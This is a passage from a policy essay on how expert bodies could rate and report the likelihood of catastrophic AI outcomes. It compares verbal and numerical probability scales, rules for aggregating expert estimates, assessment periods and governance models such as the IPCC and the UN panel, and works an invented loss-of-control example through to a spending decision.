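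The tournament's forecasters also disagreed widely. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* reports that 13 of 161 predictions were no higher than about 1 in 8 trillion, and some, mostly from superforecasters, were exactly zero. Nobody can be that sure, and these forecasters probably meant the risk was too small to worry about. A scale could give them a bottom band, such as "below 1 in a million".

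Even people who design such scales can misplace an event. Wisakanto and colleagues illustrate each level with familiar examples. They put seven heads in a row between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, but the chance is 1 in 128. They put three double sixes in a row between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, but the chance is 1 in 46,656, which belongs two levels lower. Anyone can check these placements by calculating the exact odds, which isn't possible for an AI catastrophe.

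Practice won't help forecasters much with such small probabilities either. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 3,000 independent events a 1 in 10,000 chance, when the true chance is 1 in 1,000. There is a 5% chance that none of them happens and her record looks perfect. The forecasting tournament behind the rounding study had only 380 questions.

Wisakanto and colleagues recommend splitting a scenario into steps, such as whether a dangerous capability exists, whether someone misuses it, and whether the misuse causes harm. If an assessor gives these steps probabilities of 10%, 5% and 2%, the overall probability is 1 in 10,000, but she has only had to estimate numbers of a familiar size. However, errors multiply too. If each estimate is three times too high, the overall probability is 27 times too high, which is more than a whole band. Aircraft engineers also multiply probabilities, but they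 start from parts whose failure rates they have measured. As Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge, an AI system doesn't divide into such parts, and it may fail in ways that nobody has modelled.

For now, tenfold bands are probably finer than most experts can justify. That is a reason to let assessors choose several neighbouring bands rather than to go back to a single band below 1%. An assessor who reports "between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100" is being vague, but she still tells the reader that she doesn't think the risk is one in a billion.

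Wisakanto and colleagues argue that precision matters less for global catastrophes, because even a very low probability implies large expected harm. That is a reason to take some precautions, but it doesn't help a government decide how much to spend on them.

### Words, numbers or both?

The UK's National Risk Register shows how words can mislead readers about unlikely events. Its official guide calls a 5–25% chance of a pandemic "High". Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports the same band as "highly unlikely" for a cyber attack on the water supply. Both labels are defensible, because a 5–25% chance is high for a national emergency but still means the event probably won't happen. A reader who saw only the words would think the pandemic far more likely than the cyber attack.

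The experiments with readers also supported printing numbers. For very low probabilities, odds are safer than percentages. For example, the document from the Covid-19 Inquiry gives 1 in 100,000 as "0.00001%", which is 1 in 10 million. The correct figure is 0.001%.

A group can agree on a numerical band as easily as on a word. Wisakanto and colleagues also give each band a code, such as LL-6. Nobody will confuse a code with an everyday word, but a minister would have to look up what it means.

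### Over what period, and under what conditions?

A constant chance of 1% a year adds up to about 52% by 2100, so a likelihood band means little without a stated time period. The UK government uses five years for accidents and natural hazards and two years for malicious acts, because malicious threats change faster. Short periods suit AI because it also changes fast, but they may end before anyone builds the systems that experts worry about most. An assessor could give two ratings, one for the next two years and one for the period up to a date such as 2050.

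For the register, planners rate a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which is the worst plausible version of a risk after they have excluded highly unlikely extremes. This is sensible for floods, but an AI scale should avoid it because it could exclude the outcome that needs a rating. An AI scale would work better with fixed outcomes, such as at least a million deaths and at least a billion.

The register also separates sudden emergencies from "chronic" risks that build up over years. The government assesses chronic risks by another method, and it treats AI as one of them. Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026) said in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, that loss-of-control scenarios are in the science department's separate AI risk register. Readers of the national register therefore can't compare loss of control with a pandemic, although a sudden loss of control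 would also be an emergency.

Assessors also have to state the policies they assume for each rating. Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors record the model's version, the safeguards they assume and how much the result depends on their main assumptions. The drawback is the number of ratings, because two periods, two outcomes and two levels of safeguards already require eight.

### One rating or several positions?

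When experts disagree by several orders of magnitude, the rule for combining their answers can matter more than the answers. Suppose five experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 5, 1 in 50, 1 in 500, 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 5 million:

| Rule | Result | Tenfold band |
|---|---|---|
| Highest estimate | 1 in 5 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 1 |
| Average | About 1 in 23 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| Median | 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
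| Geometric mean | About 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |

(The geometric mean averages the orders of magnitude, and a single forecast of zero would make it zero.) Forecasts from the same five experts can therefore produce four different bands.

Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors compare their reasons, revise their estimates and then keep the highest one, so that they don't underestimate the risk. But the highest of twenty estimates will usually be higher than the highest of five, so a risk could move up a band just because more people assessed it. The average makes more sense if all the experts are equally credible, though in this example one person's answer accounts for 90% of the average.

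*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), a paper from Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, suggests that the UN panel's experts include "all credible positions" in their annual report. Morse, Trager and Lall argue that this would make it easier for the experts to agree on a single report, and would show how uncertain they are. Tucker and colleagues later asked the panel for something similar. Someone would have to decide which positions are credible, and a sceptic and a pessimist might each want to exclude the other's. The assessors could avoid some of this argument by publishing every member's estimate anonymously beside the headline rating, so that readers could decide for themselves which estimates to count.

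### Who should rate, and how often?

The people who know most about advanced AI often work for the companies that build it. Morse and colleagues would exclude anyone with current ties to industry or government from the main expert committee, but would allow former employees. Each working group could include up to three specialists with industry ties, and companies would advise through a separate council. The UN chose a looser rule for its panel, which includes some members from the private sector and requires all members to disclose their interests.

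A scale would also need someone to collect the evidence behind it. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) suggests that national governments could collect and analyze most of the data, as they do for epidemics and nuclear safety, and the UN could compile their reports. This would be cheaper for the UN, and governments can require companies to hand over information. But a government whose companies lead the field might not want to report that their models are dangerous, so the panel would need a way to check the reports.

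AI risk ratings will also need revising more often than climate ratings. Morse and colleagues propose an annual report, with a working-group report and an update between annual reports, and special reports when needed. The UK government has been able to update individual risks in its own register as often as necessary since 2025, according to BCI's *Navigating Risks in 2025* (2025). With frequent revision, ratings may move with the news, and officials may stop paying attention. One safeguard is to decide in advance what calls for a new rating. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest a major model update, the discovery of a new way to exploit a system, or a scheduled review.

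### Should governments approve the ratings?

The case for copying the IPCC is mainly political. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford, argues that governments are more likely to act on findings they helped to write. It also argues that the negotiations are valuable in themselves, because the officials involved also work on policy at home. But an IPCC cycle takes five to seven years, and governments may dilute the findings. The paper argues that the risk of dilution is especially great when authors assign likelihoods to future scenarios, because there is so much uncertainty to argue about.

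They concluded that no single body could be fast, rigorous and acceptable to every government, and proposed two. The UN would run a slow, broad, IPCC-like process covering the benefits of AI as well as its risks. Independent scientists would write a separate report at least once a year on the risks of the most advanced systems. Governments might endorse the questions for this report, but they wouldn't control the answers. Likelihood ratings belong in the independent report, and the UN could then draw on them.

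Pouget and colleagues also considered the UN's committee on radiation, whose reports governments review but don't approve. They thought this model would suit AI less well, because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee avoids economic questions.

Morse and colleagues proposed a compromise within one body. A council of 40 countries would review the experts' report. Any country could add a footnote of dissent, but changing the text would require a two-thirds majority, or 27 votes. At the IPCC, by contrast, one determined government can hold up a sentence. Governments would still have considerable power under the proposal, since 27 of them could lower a rating and 14 could block approval of the whole report.

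The UN gave governments less power than either paper recommended. According to the United Nations, the 40 panel members serve in a personal capacity, report every year, and don't submit their findings for UN review or approval. They could therefore adopt a likelihood scale without asking governments to agree on each rating. But no government has committed itself to the findings. Pouget and colleagues had warned that a purely scientific process at the UN would lose the legitimacy that comes from involving member states.

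### One finding in four forms

Suppose assessors want to report the chance that loss of control over AI will kill more than a million people by the end of 2030, if safeguards stay as they are. All the numbers and ratings here are invented. The assessors think the chance is 1 in 500 if current safety tests are reliable and 1 in 20 if the tests miss something important. They see a 10% chance that the tests do miss something, so the overall probability is

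0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.68%,

or about 1 in 150. They could report it in four ways:

| Form | Finding |
|---|---|
| IPCC | If safeguards stay as they are, it is *exceptionally unlikely* that loss of control over AI will kill more than a million people by the end of 2030 (*low confidence*). |
| UK intelligence | If safeguards stay as they are, there is a *remote chance* that loss of control over AI will kill more than a million people by the end of 2030. We have *low confidence* in this judgement, because we have not seen most companies' internal test results. |
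| Food safety | If safeguards stay as they are, it is *almost impossible (0–1% probability)* that loss of control over AI will kill more than a million people by the end of 2030. This allows for the chance that tests miss dangerous behaviour. We could not assess the effect of unreported incidents, and have assumed that there are none. |
| Numerical range with reasons | If safeguards stay as they are, the chance that loss of control over AI will kill more than a million people by the end of 2030 is *about 1 in 150*. It is *1 in 500* if current tests are reliable and *1 in 20* if they miss something important, and we see a *10%* chance that they do. Strict controls on what AI agents can access would lower the overall chance to *about 1 in 1,000*. Our individual estimates run from *1 in 5,000* to *1 in 10*. |

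Now suppose a minister has to decide whether to spend $12 billion on those access controls, and she values preventing the catastrophe at $5,000 billion. From the IPCC version, she knows only that the probability is somewhere between 0% and 1%. Even if the controls removed the whole risk, they could be worth anything from nothing to $50 billion. She also can't tell whether the authors have already allowed for their doubts about the tests. (Strict IPCC authors might give her even less, such as "limited evidence, low agreement".)

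"Remote chance" goes up to about 5% on the British scale, so the range is even wider, from $0 to $250 billion. But the intelligence version gives her a next step, which is to ask the companies for their test results.

The food safety version already includes the doubts about the tests and a warning about unreported incidents, but its range is no narrower than the IPCC's. The words could also mislead her badly, because "almost impossible" can describe a 1 in 150 chance, and few people would board an aircraft with that chance of crashing.

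With the fourth version, she can calculate that the controls lower the risk by about 0.58 percentage points, which is worth $29 billion, so they are worth buying. She can also see that this depends on whether the tests are reliable. If they are, the risk is only 1 in 500, and removing it completely would be worth $10 billion, less than the controls cost. If she has time, she might therefore pay for better tests first.

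Some of this advantage comes from length, since assessors could add the effect of access controls to the other forms too. The fourth version also requires assessors to put a number on how much they trust the tests, which may be as hard as estimating the risk itself.
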